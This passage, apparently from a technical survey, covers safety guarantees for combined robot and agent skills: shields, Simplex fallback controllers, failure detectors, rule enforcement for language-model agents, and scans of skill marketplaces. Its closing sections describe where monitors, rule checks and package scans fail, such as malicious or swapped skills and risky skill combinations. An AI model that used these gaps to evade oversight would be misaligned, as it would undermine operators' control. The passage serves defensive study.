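| Chance of a violation if the robot waits for ever | 0 | 1 |

The test results will almost certainly look the same in both versions, but the long-run probability of a violation is 0 in one version and 1 in the other. More tests would not settle which version is correct, because the probability of a roll could be even smaller.

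Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy from finitely many samples of an unknown environment only if every run definitively meets or violates the requirement within a known number of steps. "Never take a drum into the bay" does not qualify, because a run can violate it at any time.

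In their example, an agent has two actions that nearly always do nothing. With a small probability *p*, one leads to a harmless state and the other to a forbidden one, and the agent does not know which is which. After *N* tries, the chance that it has seen either event is at most $1-(1-p)^N$. If *p* is one in a billion, that chance is at most about 0.1% after a million tries. An agent that has seen neither event has to guess, and if it keeps choosing the wrong action, it will eventually reach the forbidden state with probability one.

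In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion for safety constraints at about the same time. They describe two environments whose transition probabilities differ by at most δ. However small δ is, the best policy for one has no chance of keeping the constraint in the other. Both papers are about learning a policy, but the waiting robot shows that the same difficulty applies to certifying a fixed policy.

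### What a time limit or a known structure adds

A time limit makes small errors in the model tolerable. If each step has a violation probability of *p*, the probability over an episode of at most *H* steps is

$$1-(1-p)^H \le Hp$$

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of this bound. Suppose that for every state and action, two models' distributions over the next state differ by at most η in total variation, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. Any policy can then be simulated in both models with shared randomness, so that the two runs separate at any given step with probability at most η. The runs are identical until they separate, and they separate within *H* steps with probability at most *Hη*. The policy's probability of a violation within *H* steps therefore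 differs by at most *Hη* between the two models.

If each episode is limited to 500 steps, extensive tests can certify the waiting robot. After 10,000 steps without a roll, engineers can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 0.0003, which bounds the violation probability at 0.15 per episode. To lower that bound to 0.001, they would need 1.5 million steps without a roll. These figures cover one action in one state, and every other action the robot might take needs its own tests.

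For unbounded runs, engineers need to know something about which transitions are possible. If a high kerb separates the depot from the bay, they can rule out a roll without taking any samples. Castellano and colleagues make the weaker assumption of a minimum transition probability, but a floor where the robot rolls once in a million steps would probably violate it without a roll appearing in the tests.

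### Robust shielding

The method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues builds a shield when the transition probabilities are known only as intervals. It has four steps:

1. Sample every action in every state, and compute an interval for the probability of each outcome. With more samples, the intervals get narrower.
2. Build the product with the safety automaton.
3. For each product state, compute the violation probability β of the safest policy, assuming the worst probabilities that the intervals allow.
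4. Give each run a violation budget, and allow only choices that keep within it.

Step 3 treats the unknown probabilities as the moves of an opponent. Let $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ be the set of probability distributions that fit the intervals for action *a* in state *s*. β is 1 in a violation state, and elsewhere

$$\beta(s) = \min_a \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,\beta(s')$$

To find the maximum, a program gives each outcome its lowest permitted probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous outcomes first. It repeats this calculation until the values settle.

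In step 4, the budget starts at the permitted violation probability for the run. Whenever the agent acts, it assigns a new budget to each possible next state *s'*, which must be at least β(*s'*). The shield checks that the expected new budget is no higher than the current one, even under the worst probabilities. A violation state needs a budget of 1 and the expected budget never rises, so the chance of reaching a violation state is at most the starting budget, by the same argument as for the gambler in an unfavourable game.

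In this example, the loaded robot keeps moving from the depot to C1. On each move, its true probability of slipping into the bay is 0.02, and the limit for the run is 0.05. The table uses a 95% interval for the slip probability.

| Test moves | Slips | Interval | Moves to C1 that the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.002 to 0.070 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.012 to 0.031 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.017 to 0.023 | 2 |
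| Exact value known | | 0.02 | 2 |

With only 100 tests, the shield blocks a move that is within the limit, because the slip probability could be as high as 0.07. Intervals for a whole map would be wider, because they all have to be right at once. The shield can also allow a move at random part of the time, which the table leaves out.

The guarantee combines a confidence level with a limit on the probability of a violation. For example, there may be 95% confidence that every interval contains the true value. If they all do, every policy behind the shield stays within the limit. If an interval is wrong, the same faulty shield runs in every later episode, so the error doesn't average out.

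Knowing the structure is essential here too. Without it, even after a thousand trials of an action without a violation, the probability of a violation could still be about 0.004 per step. If every action carries such a risk, the worst-case probability of a violation over an unbounded run is one, and no shield can meet the limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the possible transitions are known or that each has a known minimum probability.

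They also prove that, under some further conditions, their shield allows every policy that is safe for all probabilities within the intervals. This is compatible with Heck and colleagues' proof that some environments have no shield that is both safe and fully permissive, because the two shields observe different things. In Heck and colleagues' two-job example, the shield cannot observe what the agent would have done in the other job. In the budget method, the agent must commit in advance, for example by assigning a budget of 1 to job 1 and 0 to job 2, which averages 0.5.

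Existing skills were not trained to assign budgets, so something else has to assign them when an agent recombines the skills. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' implementation gives every next state the same extra budget. With two jobs, each would get 0.5, and the shield would not allow either shortcut outright.

They tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming buffer, a grid with bombs, and a Pacman game. They compared it with a shield built as if the measured frequencies were exact. With small or moderate samples, that shield frequently earned a high reward but often failed to meet the limit. The robust shields met the limit in every environment where the team could build them. With few samples, they earned less reward, and in the slippery version of Pacman the intervals were too wide for any shield to exist. With more samples, the reward approached that of a shield with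 exact probabilities.

These tests are a weak check on the safety figures, and the proof is much stronger evidence. In four of the six environments, the limit allowed violations in up to half of all episodes, and each evaluation used only 15 episodes. Pacman's limit was 5%, but a policy with a 10% chance of a violation in each episode would still complete 15 episodes without one about a fifth of the time.

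The amount of data needed may be the main obstacle on a real robot. The Pacman shield's model has only 4,624 states because it ignores the coins, which don't affect safety. Even so, 20,000 samples per state, the largest number the team used, comes to 92 million samples for each action. A simulator can produce that many. On the real warehouse floor, however, 1,000 loaded test moves towards C1 would put the drum in the bay about twenty times, so engineers would need a harmless dummy drum that behaves like a real one.

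Once the samples are collected, the same shield covers every order of skills as long as the dynamics stay the same. If the floor gets wet, for example, the true probabilities may fall outside the intervals.

### Proofs with unknown parameters

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, describe a shield that can adapt to some changes in dynamics without a new proof. Engineers write equations of motion that contain unknown quantities, and prove safety for any true bounds on those quantities. While the system runs, it measures the unknowns and tightens the bounds, so the shield blocks fewer actions.

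One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point. The controller commands an acceleration *u*, but the train's actual acceleration is

$$a = \theta u + \varphi$$

where θ and φ are unknown. Let *B* be the strongest braking that the controller can command. If θ is at least $\underline{\theta}$ and φ is at most $\bar{\varphi}$, the train can always slow down at a rate of at least $\underline{\theta}B - \bar{\varphi}$. From speed *v*, it can therefore stop within

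$$\frac{v^2}{2(\underline{\theta}B - \bar{\varphi})}$$

The shield allows an acceleration only if the train could still stop in time after one more control cycle.

Suppose the train is moving at 20 metres per second and *B* is 1 metre per second squared. With cautious initial bounds of $\underline{\theta} = 0.6$ and $\bar{\varphi} = 0.1$, the shield has to allow 400 metres for stopping. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, it has to allow only 235 metres, and the proof stays the same.

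Engineers have to prove several things once, with the help of a theorem prover where necessary:

- The invariant rules out a violation, and every permitted action preserves it.
- In every state that satisfies the invariant, at least one action is allowed.
- Tighter bounds never turn a state that satisfies the invariant into one that does not.
- Each rule for deriving a bound from measurements is sound.

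Because measurements are noisy, any bound derived from them has some chance ε of being wrong. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the bound is the average of *n* measurements plus a margin of

$$\frac{\sigma z_{\varepsilon}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $z_{\varepsilon}$ is the number of standard deviations that the noise exceeds with probability ε. With σ = 0.1 and ε = one in a million, the margin is 0.48 for one measurement and 0.048 for a hundred.

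Each update subtracts its ε from a fixed safety budget. When the budget runs out, the shield makes no more updates that depend on noisy measurements, but it can keep using bounds that apply to the whole track. The probability of any violation, over a run of any length, is at most the original budget. This does not conflict with the impossibility results, because the equation makes a measurement of φ in one place apply everywhere on the track, whereas in the earlier examples a tested step gives no information about an untested one.

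A learned policy can decide when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must not base those decisions on the measured values. If each of a hundred independent measurements has a 1% chance of giving a bound that is too low, a policy that always picks the lowest will be wrong 63% of the time. For a similar reason, the system must not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

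Feng and colleagues compared an agent without a shield, one with fixed bounds and one with an adaptive shield. In their tests, one train went up and down a single hill, and another ran on tracks with varying slopes. A robot had to find a bridge across a river at night, and an aircraft had to avoid another aircraft.

| Test | Training crashes without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with fixed bounds | Reward with adaptive shield |
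|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train, uneven tracks and precise sensor | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train, smoother tracks and noisy sensor | 94 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a crash during or after training. The adaptive shield recovered most of the reward lost under fixed bounds and increased training time by at most 15%.

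In a new setting, the robot can start with loose bounds and a new risk budget, and use the same proof for any combination of skills. But the budgets add up across episodes. Feng and colleagues used a budget of one in ten million per episode in most tests, which allows a total risk of up to one in a thousand over 10,000 episodes.

The new setting must also fit the equation. The shield can adapt to a train with weaker brakes, because that only changes θ. If θ varies along the track because some rails are icy, the model is wrong and more measurements may not help. Engineers can write a model in which a quantity varies with position, as Feng and colleagues did for the slope, but they must then assume a limit on how quickly it changes.

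### When the labels are wrong

All these proofs concern labels such as "in the bay". On a real robot, the labelling function may be a neural network that processes camera images, and it can make mistakes. If it fails to detect the bay, the shield will let a loaded robot drive in, even though the proof about the model is correct.

Suppose the robot recognises the bay by a floor marking that the camera misses in 1% of approaches. A loaded robot keeps returning to the depot and trying to enter the bay, as in the loop in the section on shields. If misses are independent, the chance that the drum has ended up in the bay after *k* approaches is $1 - 0.99^k$.

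| Approaches in an episode | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 200 | 87% |

The miss rate must be at most 0.002% to keep the violation probability below 0.1% over 50 approaches. Confirming that with 95% confidence takes about 150,000 test approaches without a miss.

The detector's misses are often not independent, because the robot sees much the same image each time it returns to the depot doorway. Even so, the chance of at least one miss is at most the number of approaches times the miss rate per approach. That rate has to be the one for this doorway, because a detector that misses 1% of markings on average might miss 20% of them from the angle at which the robot sees them there.

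Mistakes about the load can be worse, because they persist in the safety automaton's state. If the robot wrongly registers that it has put its drum down, the automaton moves to "empty" and stays there until the next pickup, so the shield allows the robot into the bay while it is still carrying the drum. If false put-downs occur at a rate of one per thousand steps, a robot that carries a drum for 200 steps has an 18% chance of making this mistake at least once. A false pickup only makes the robot take the long route.

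A shield that tracks every state the robot might be in is safe only if the true state is among them, and a detector that can miss the bay may cause the shield to rule out the true state. If the shield never uses a fallible reading to rule out a state, it may soon have no action that is safe in all the remaining states. A useful guarantee then has to allow a small probability of error.

Watson and colleagues' 2025 bound on the racing car's crash probability includes perception errors, but it holds only for the conditions in which they measured those errors. In dimmer light, the network might make more mistakes, so the team would need new measurements even if the car and track had not changed.

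In Feng and colleagues' method, the safety budget covers noise in the measurements of unknown quantities, but the shield still needs the exact position and speed. The noise must also have the assumed distribution. If a sensor in the example with σ = 0.1 always reads 0.1 too low, a single measurement gives a margin of 0.48, which is wide enough that the bound is wrong only about once in 10,000 times. With a hundred measurements, the margin shrinks to 0.048, less than the sensor's error, and the bound is almost certainly wrong.

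In their bridge test, the shield handles a missing label more cautiously. The robot does not know where the bridge is and can detect it only from nearby with its lamp on. Until it does, the shield treats the whole river as forbidden. The robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. When the shield's updates were switched off, the robot never learned to cross.

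## Unverified skills, monitors and fallback controllers

Contracts, success probabilities and merged value functions all require knowing how each skill behaves, and for many skills nobody knows. A skill may be a neural network with billions of parameters, far too large for a verifier to check, or a sealed program from another company that takes sensor readings and returns commands. An engineer can still test such a skill from the outside, or surround it with components that enforce the constraint whatever the skill does.

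### How many tests a sealed skill needs

If a skill fails with probability *p* per episode, it passes *n* independent episodes with probability $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true failure probability is below *p*, an engineer needs enough failure-free episodes to bring this figure down to 0.05:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If a job uses fifty skills and has to succeed 99% of the time, each skill can have a failure probability of at most about 0.0002. Confirming that for one skill takes about 15,000 episodes without a failure, or 52 days of continuous running at five minutes per episode. If one episode fails, the total rises to about 23,700. For ten different skills, being 95% confident about all ten together takes about 26,500 episodes per skill without a failure.

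The bound covers only the start states that the tests sampled, in the same proportions. A new order of skills can change those proportions, as it did for Recharge and the gate in the yard. A skill may also fail only on rare inputs that random tests will probably miss.

A clean test record is weaker evidence that a skill is safe if engineers chose the skill because of that record. Suppose engineers train 250 versions of a skill, each of which fails in 3% of episodes, and test each version on 100 episodes. About twelve versions will pass every test by luck. To get a valid bound on the failure rate of the version they choose, the engineers have to test it on new episodes.

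Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that unsafe policies can pass a short test. They trained more than 250 policies to steer an agent past obstacles in a simple two-dimensional world and kept the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, yet a verifier found inputs that would make each of them behave unsafely. In a separate comparison, the same policies had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62%. If these are shares of episodes, a policy with a rate of 0.33% has a 72% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision.

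### What a monitor can report

A monitor checks the run itself, so it does not depend on the test conditions. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart gave monitors for temporal logic three verdicts. The verdict is "kept" if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the requirement, "broken" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise. Some requirements rule out one or both of the first two verdicts.

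| Requirement | When the monitor can report "kept" | When it can report "broken" |
|---|---|---|
| Never take a drum into the bay | Never | When a loaded robot enters |
| Eventually recharge | On reaching the charger | Never |
| Recharge within thirty moves | On reaching the charger in time | After thirty moves without charging |
| Recharge again and again for ever | Never | Never |

For a safety constraint such as the first one, the monitor stays at "undecided" while the agent can still avoid a violation, and also after a violation has become unavoidable in practice, as it has for the loaded robot that must charge within three moves and avoid the bay.

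### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000, Fred Schneider, who co-wrote the definition of safety used here, proved that a monitor that works by stopping a program just before a forbidden step can enforce only safety properties. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later showed that monitors that can also hold back actions and insert new ones can enforce some requirements that are not safety properties. For example, if a stock system must eventually log every withdrawal, the monitor can hold back each withdrawal until its log entry arrives. If the entry never arrives, the withdrawal never happens.

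Both results assume that the monitor can act before a step takes effect, and Schneider's monitor also assumes that stopping is safe. A program that stops does nothing more, but a robot moving at 2 metres per second keeps rolling after its software stops. A monitor also cannot hold back a movement until it has determined whether the movement is acceptable.

A monitor that acts only on the verdict "broken" therefore acts too late to prevent a physical violation. By the time it reports a loaded robot in the bay, the drum is already there. The alarm can still limit the damage and alert the operator that some assumption was wrong.

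### Handing over while the fallback can still recover

In 2001, Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which lets an untrusted controller run for as long as a simpler, trusted one could still take over safely. In this setting, the untrusted controller is the learned skill and the trusted one is the fallback controller.

Let *R* be the set of product states from which the fallback controller would keep the constraint at every later step. At each check, let Next(*x*) be the set of all states that the system could pass through before the following check, starting from *x*, whatever commands the skill sends. The switching rule is

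$$\text{let the skill continue if } \text{Next}(x) \subseteq R; \text{ otherwise hand over}$$

Suppose the run starts in *R*. If the rule lets the skill continue, every state up to the next check is also in *R*. If the rule switches to the fallback controller, the current state is in *R*, so the controller can maintain the constraint from there. By induction, the system never leaves *R*, where no state violates the constraint. As with a shield, the proof does not depend on any assumptions about the skill, so the guarantee covers any combination of skills, including sealed ones.

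Take a robot that drives towards an obstacle at its top speed of 2 metres per second. Its fallback controller brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and the switch checks the distance every 0.1 seconds. With speed *v*, braking rate *b* and checking interval *T*, the robot must hand over at a distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + vT = \frac{2^2}{2 \times 1} + 2 \times 0.1 = 2.2 \text{ metres}$$

The robot needs 2 metres to stop, and the skill could move it another 0.2 metres before the next check. If the robot is 2.25 metres from an obstacle at one check, the skill may continue, because the robot will still be at least 2.05 metres away at the next. At 2.05 metres, the switch transfers control to the fallback controller, which stops the robot 5 centimetres from the obstacle.

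The table gives the speed at which the robot hits the obstacle if it starts braking later.

| Distance when braking starts | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 0 |
| 1.9 m | 0.45 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1.4 m/s |
| 0 (alarm on contact) | 2.0 m/s |

If the robot could go faster than 2 metres per second, the calculation would have to include the worst command the skill could send. For example, a skill that accelerated at 1 metre per second squared until the next check would bring the robot to 2.1 metres per second and increase the switching distance to 2.41 metres.

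In the warehouse, the fallback controller can stand still. Standing still satisfies the constraint from all fifteen ordinary product states, so the switch takes over only when a loaded robot is about to enter the bay, as the shield does. The two methods can differ on other maps. A shield computes its winning region from everything the robot could do, while *R* includes only the states that one fallback controller can handle. A fallback controller that only brakes will take over 2.2 metres from a pillar that the skill might have steered around.

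The switch can return control to the skill once the robot has slowed down. At 1 metre per second, for example, the switching distance is only 0.71 metres, even allowing for the skill to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared until the next check. But if the skill then accelerates again, the robot will alternate between the two controllers until it stops just short of the obstacle, satisfying the constraint but never finishing its task.

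### What still needs verifying

The Simplex architecture removes the skill from the safety proof, but four other parts remain.

| Part | What someone must show | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Its readings arrive on time, with errors inside known limits | At 2 m/s, a reading that is 0.3 seconds old puts the robot 0.6 metres too far back |
| Switch | It finishes every check on time, and the skill cannot delay or override it | The skill freezes the computer that both of them use |
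| Fallback controller | It keeps the constraint from every state in *R* | It brakes well on its own but tips over a robot with a raised load |
| Model | The real robot and its surroundings behave no worse than the proof assumes | On a wet floor, the robot brakes at only 0.5 m/s², so even if it starts braking at 2.2 metres, it hits the obstacle at 1.3 m/s |

The model must also cover anything else that moves. The robot needs up to 2.1 seconds from the last safe check to come to rest, and a person walking towards it at 1 metre per second covers up to 2.1 metres in that time. The switching distance is then 4.3 metres.

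These proofs are usually much easier than verifying a large network, since a braking rule may take only a few lines of code. Engineers can also do them once for a whole library of skills. But every skill then depends on the same four parts, so one wrong braking figure invalidates the guarantee for all of them.

### Shielding only where a network is unverified

If engineers have a network's weights, they can verify part of it and use a shield for the rest. Corsi and colleagues developed this method in 2024 to reduce the time shields take. In their two-dimensional world, a shield that checked every action made the agent 31 to 40 times slower, although it changed only 5% to 11% of actions.

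Their method has four steps:

1. Split the space of possible inputs into regions, and use random samples to estimate which regions are safe.
2. Run a verifier on every region that looks safe. If it finds an unsafe input, count the region as unsafe.
3. Merge the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 on average, into a smaller number of larger ones. The larger regions may include some safe inputs.
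4. While the agent runs, call the shield only when the current input lies in an unsafe region.

The network's own action meets the requirement in a verified region, and the shield corrects the action if necessary everywhere else. Every step therefore meets the requirement if the shield and its model are correct. However, the requirement must cover enough future steps, because a rule that forbids only a collision at the next step would let a robot moving at 2 metres per second come within a metre of a wall.

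Corsi and colleagues tested five policies in the two-dimensional world and five in a simulation of a robot finding its way with local sensors.

| | Two-dimensional world | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown with the shield always on | 31 to 40 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Share of steps with the shield on under the new method | 29% to 45% | 1% to 62% |
| Slowdown under the new method | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

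Verification took about two hours per policy in the two-dimensional world. For robot navigation, the team skipped the verifier to save time and relied on the estimates from step 1. The guarantee for every step therefore applies only to the two-dimensional world, and the navigation results have only a weaker, probabilistic guarantee.

For a library of skills, engineers would divide up each network's inputs once, and the result would hold in whatever order the skills ran, as long as the requirement stayed the same. Merging value functions creates a new policy, which would need its own division and another two hours.

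### Checking recovery with a learned model

The switching rule requires predicting what the fallback controller could do from the next state. When there are no reliable equations of motion, Goodall and Belardinelli learn a model from data while the robot runs. They use Gaussian processes, which give every prediction a margin of uncertainty that grows where data are sparse. The fallback controller is a simple linear one with a known invariant, and is not learned.

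Before each action, the program predicts the state after the skill's chosen action and after each of a fixed number of further steps under the fallback controller. Each prediction is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. If all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant, the program takes the skill's action. Otherwise, it uses the fallback controller.

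The program could instead simulate many random runs for each decision. By the testing formula above, it would need about 460,000 runs per decision for a risk of one in 100,000 per step and 99% confidence. Goodall and Belardinelli give 46,000, which is the figure for a risk of one in 10,000. Their ellipsoids need no sampling, but the guarantee also depends on the true distribution of states being close to normal.

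After training, the measured safety probability was 1.000 in all ten test environments, averaged over five training runs. Several details limit what this figure means:

- **Early violations.** The system did break constraints early in training, before the model was accurate.
- **A weaker proved bound.** For balancing a pole on a cart for 200 steps, the paper gives a guaranteed safety probability of 0.98. That matches a risk of one in 10,000 per step. The stated risk of one in 100,000 would give 0.998.
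- **Lost reward.** In a version where the cart also had to reach a target speed, the shielded agent earned 31 points. An agent trained with an ordinary expected-cost constraint earned 152 and was safe in 98% of episodes.

In the most instructive test, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling. It never fell and earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright, but only because the fallback controller overrode the learned policy at every step. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant overriding to the small invariant of their linear controller, and they say that finding larger invariants for complex machines is an open problem. An operator who adds a fallback controller to a new skill should therefore record how often the controller takes over, as well as how often the constraint fails.

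### When the fallback controller is itself learned

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents another system, which can also learn the fallback policy. It works on product states, so it also covers constraints that depend on earlier events. One policy learns to collect reward, while the fallback policy learns only to minimise the probability of ever reaching the violation state. The system lets the first policy take an action if the risk of taking it and then following the fallback policy is below the limit $\epsilon_t$ for that step. These limits add up to at most ε, the permitted risk for the run.

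How the system calculates that risk determines what it can guarantee.

| Mode | What it uses | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Known transition probabilities | From the first episode, since the program calculates the fallback policy and its risk in advance |
| Model-based | Probabilities estimated from counts of past transitions | With a stated confidence, once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough |
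| Model-free | Risk values learned directly from experience | Only in the limit of endless training |

The model-based guarantee requires a number of visits to each state and action that grows as

$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

where *H* is the number of steps the program looks ahead, ε′ is the permitted error in the risk, and δ is the chance that the estimates are wrong. For a warehouse with sixteen states and four actions, looking thirty steps ahead with ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about a billion visits each, before any constant factor. The formula is a worst case, and the method may work well with far less data, but the proof does not cover it until then.

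All three modes also assume that danger appears within a fixed number of steps. That is, if an action's risk over an unlimited run is above the limit, its risk over the next *H* steps must be above it too. This is reasonable for a car that has passed its last chance to brake, but not for a robot that waits forever on a slope where it has a one-in-a-million chance of rolling at each step.

The main theorem also undercounts risk, because it allows the fallback policy a risk of up to ε at the start and then allows the steps to add up to another ε in total. Suppose the risk budget ε is 0.05, and the robot's only possible first move has a risk of 0.04, after which it could stay safe forever. The fallback policy's risk at the start is then 0.04, which is allowed. If the limit at the second step is 0.025, the skill may then take a shortcut with a risk of 0.02, for a total risk of 0.059, which is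 over the budget. A safe correction is to require that the fallback policy's risk at the start and the limits for the individual steps add up to no more than ε.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the exact mode with ProbShield, an earlier method that divides a risk budget among the possible next states. Each entry gives the measured safety probability, then the reward.

| Environment | Required safety | Exact mode | ProbShield |
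|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951, −21.4 | 0.990, −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000, 1.00 | 0.978, 0.93 |
| Grid with coloured bombs | 0.99 | 0.997, 26.3 | 0.985, 19.0 |
| Small Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997, 1.00 | 0.993, 0.97 |

Each method fell short of the requirement once, by no more than the reported margin of error. The learned modes met the requirement in almost every environment, and most of the exceptions were in the larger ones.

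For games with image inputs, the system uses a neural network to predict the results of actions. In one test, an Atari game, a submarine had to surface within thirty steps of picking up a diver. The system had a low violation rate and earned more reward than the methods it was compared with. These results are only empirical, because the guarantee requires the network's predictions to be accurate enough, and nobody has proved that they are.

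Once the program has computed or learned a fallback policy with a known risk, engineers can use it to back up any combination of existing skills. A new constraint changes the automaton, so the program needs a new fallback policy even if the skills stay the same. Producing that policy takes only computation in the exact mode, but the learned modes need more experience of the world, including experience of violations.

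### Failure detectors for general-purpose robot policies

Fallback controllers need a known set of recoverable states, which is hard to define for a robot that handles arbitrary household objects. Many such robots now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Researchers have built detectors that assign a failure score to each moment of a run and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *SAFE* (2025) is an early example, and several later detectors build on it.

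Engineers often set the threshold using conformal prediction. Suppose they have 99 successful runs and record the highest failure score in each. If they set the threshold at the 95th-lowest of these scores, a new successful run has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm, provided that it comes from the same conditions as the other 99. This method requires no other assumption about the scores.

This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, because the calculation uses only successful runs. For example, a threshold higher than any score the detector can give would never cause a false alarm and would miss every failure. Engineers can find out how many failures a detector catches only by measuring.

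*FailureSpot* (2026) uses a threshold of this kind that changes over the course of a run. It sets the threshold using successful runs from tasks the detector has seen, then measures accuracy on tasks it has not. This is a useful test for recombination, but the new runs come from different conditions, so even the limit on false alarms may not hold. *SentryVLA* (2026) also notes that conformal bounds depend on their calibration assumptions. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this weakness by training and calibrating a detector with deliberately altered examples, to test whether it performs better when conditions change.

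A high detection rate can still be inadequate for a long job. If a skill fails in 1% of runs and the detector catches 90% of the failures, 0.1% of runs contain an undetected failure. Over a job of fifty runs, the chance of at least one undetected failure is about 5%.

A detector trained on task failures may also miss violations of a safety constraint. For *FailureSpot*, people reviewed each run frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task, for example by missing an object or getting stuck. A loaded warehouse robot that drives smoothly through the bay to the charger breaks the constraint but completes its task without any such failure.

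None of these detectors guarantees that every episode will satisfy a safety constraint, but they are still worth adding to a Simplex switch. Switching to the fallback controller early is always safe while the state is in *R*, so an alarm can trigger the switch without affecting the proof. A missed alarm doesn't affect the proof either, because the switching rule still applies.

### Rules for language-model agents

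Software agents built on language models are better suited to Schneider's kind of enforcement, because a program can hold back an email or a payment before it takes effect. *AgentSpec* (2025) provides a small language for writing enforcement rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, if the agent is about to transfer money (the trigger) and the amount is above a limit (the condition), a rule might ask the user for confirmation (the response). The system has versions for agents that run code, control robots or drive vehicles.

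Rules about a single action cannot express every constraint. For the risk of one package reading private files and another sending them over the network, the rule needs a memory. A safety automaton with two ordinary states is enough:

| Current state | Agent reads a private file | Agent sends data over the network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing private read | Move to "private file read" | Allow |
| Private file read | Allow | Block |

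*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of events. Agent-C translates the rules into logical formulas and uses them to restrict what the language model can generate, so the model cannot produce a forbidden call. This is a form of masking, as in a pre-shield. In the reported tests, the agents followed the rules in every case and caused no harm.

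The 100% figure is a test result, but the mechanism behind it can support a guarantee for every episode. If every action passes through the check and the check applies the rule correctly, no sequence of actions can break the rule, including sequences from packages that nobody has combined before. The guarantee covers only the rule as written, so a rule that names only the email tool will not stop the same data from being sent out through a general command line. Agent-C's developers also found that language models can write rules from policies in ordinary English, which saves work, but someone has to check the translation.

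Whether a rule is enforced also depends on the response it triggers. Blocking the action enforces the rule. *AgentSpec* also lets the agent examine its own behaviour, but the outcome then depends on the judgement of the model the rule was meant to control. Asking the user leaves the decision to a person, who may approve something unsafe.

Stopping is usually a safe fallback for software, but not always. Suppose an agent locks customer accounts while it updates them, and a rule requires it to unlock each one within ten actions. If the system blocks the agent halfway through, the account stays locked, which violates the rule. Before the agent locks an account, a sound check would have to confirm that the agent will still be able to unlock it, which is the same calculation as for the braking robot.

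### Skills from a marketplace

Many agents use skill packages written by strangers. Operators often rely on automatic scans to check these packages, so the accuracy of the scans matters. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, scanned 31,132 packages and found at least one flaw in 26.1% of them, counting both careless code and deliberate attacks. In 5.2% of packages, the scanner found severe patterns that strongly suggested malicious intent.

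On 200 hand-labelled packages, 86.7% of the scanner's warnings were correct, and it found 82.5% of the flawed packages. If those rates hold for the whole collection, about 1,500 (6.5%) of the 23,000 packages that passed still have a flaw. If flaws are independent, an agent with five packages that passed would then have a 29% chance of containing at least one flawed package.

Scanners' results also differ widely. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 packages and found that scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of those they examined. Five scanners all examined the same 27,111 packages. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 (0.12%) were flagged by all five.

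Many of the warnings are probably false. Holzbauer and colleagues compared the package in each of 2,887 flagged cases with the software project it came from, and only fifteen (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That rate applies only to cases that scanners had already flagged, not to all packages. The comparison would also miss a harmful package if an attacker had built a convincing project around it.

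They also found 121 packages whose listings pointed to abandoned project addresses. A stranger could take over one of these addresses and replace the package after it had passed its scan. Evidence about a sealed skill, whether from a scan or from 15,000 test episodes, applies only to the exact version examined. An operator can store a digital fingerprint of that version and refuse to run anything that doesn't match it.

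Even a perfect scan of single packages would miss dangerous combinations. *When Safe Skills Collide* reports that its program flagged 22.25% of the pairs of individually acceptable packages. Based on a person's review of 200 matches between a pair and a forbidden pattern, the paper estimates that about 18% of all such matches were real risks. With a further assumption about how the matches overlap, it estimates that about 4% of pairs are risky. At that rate, an agent with twenty randomly chosen packages, which form 190 pairs, would have seven or eight risky pairs on average.

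Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, looked for longer chains, in which the agent passes the output of one package to the next until it reaches a forbidden operation. They found 612 such chains among 13,598 packages that had all passed a marketplace's security review. In 13.7% of the chains, a second scanner had also labelled every package safe.

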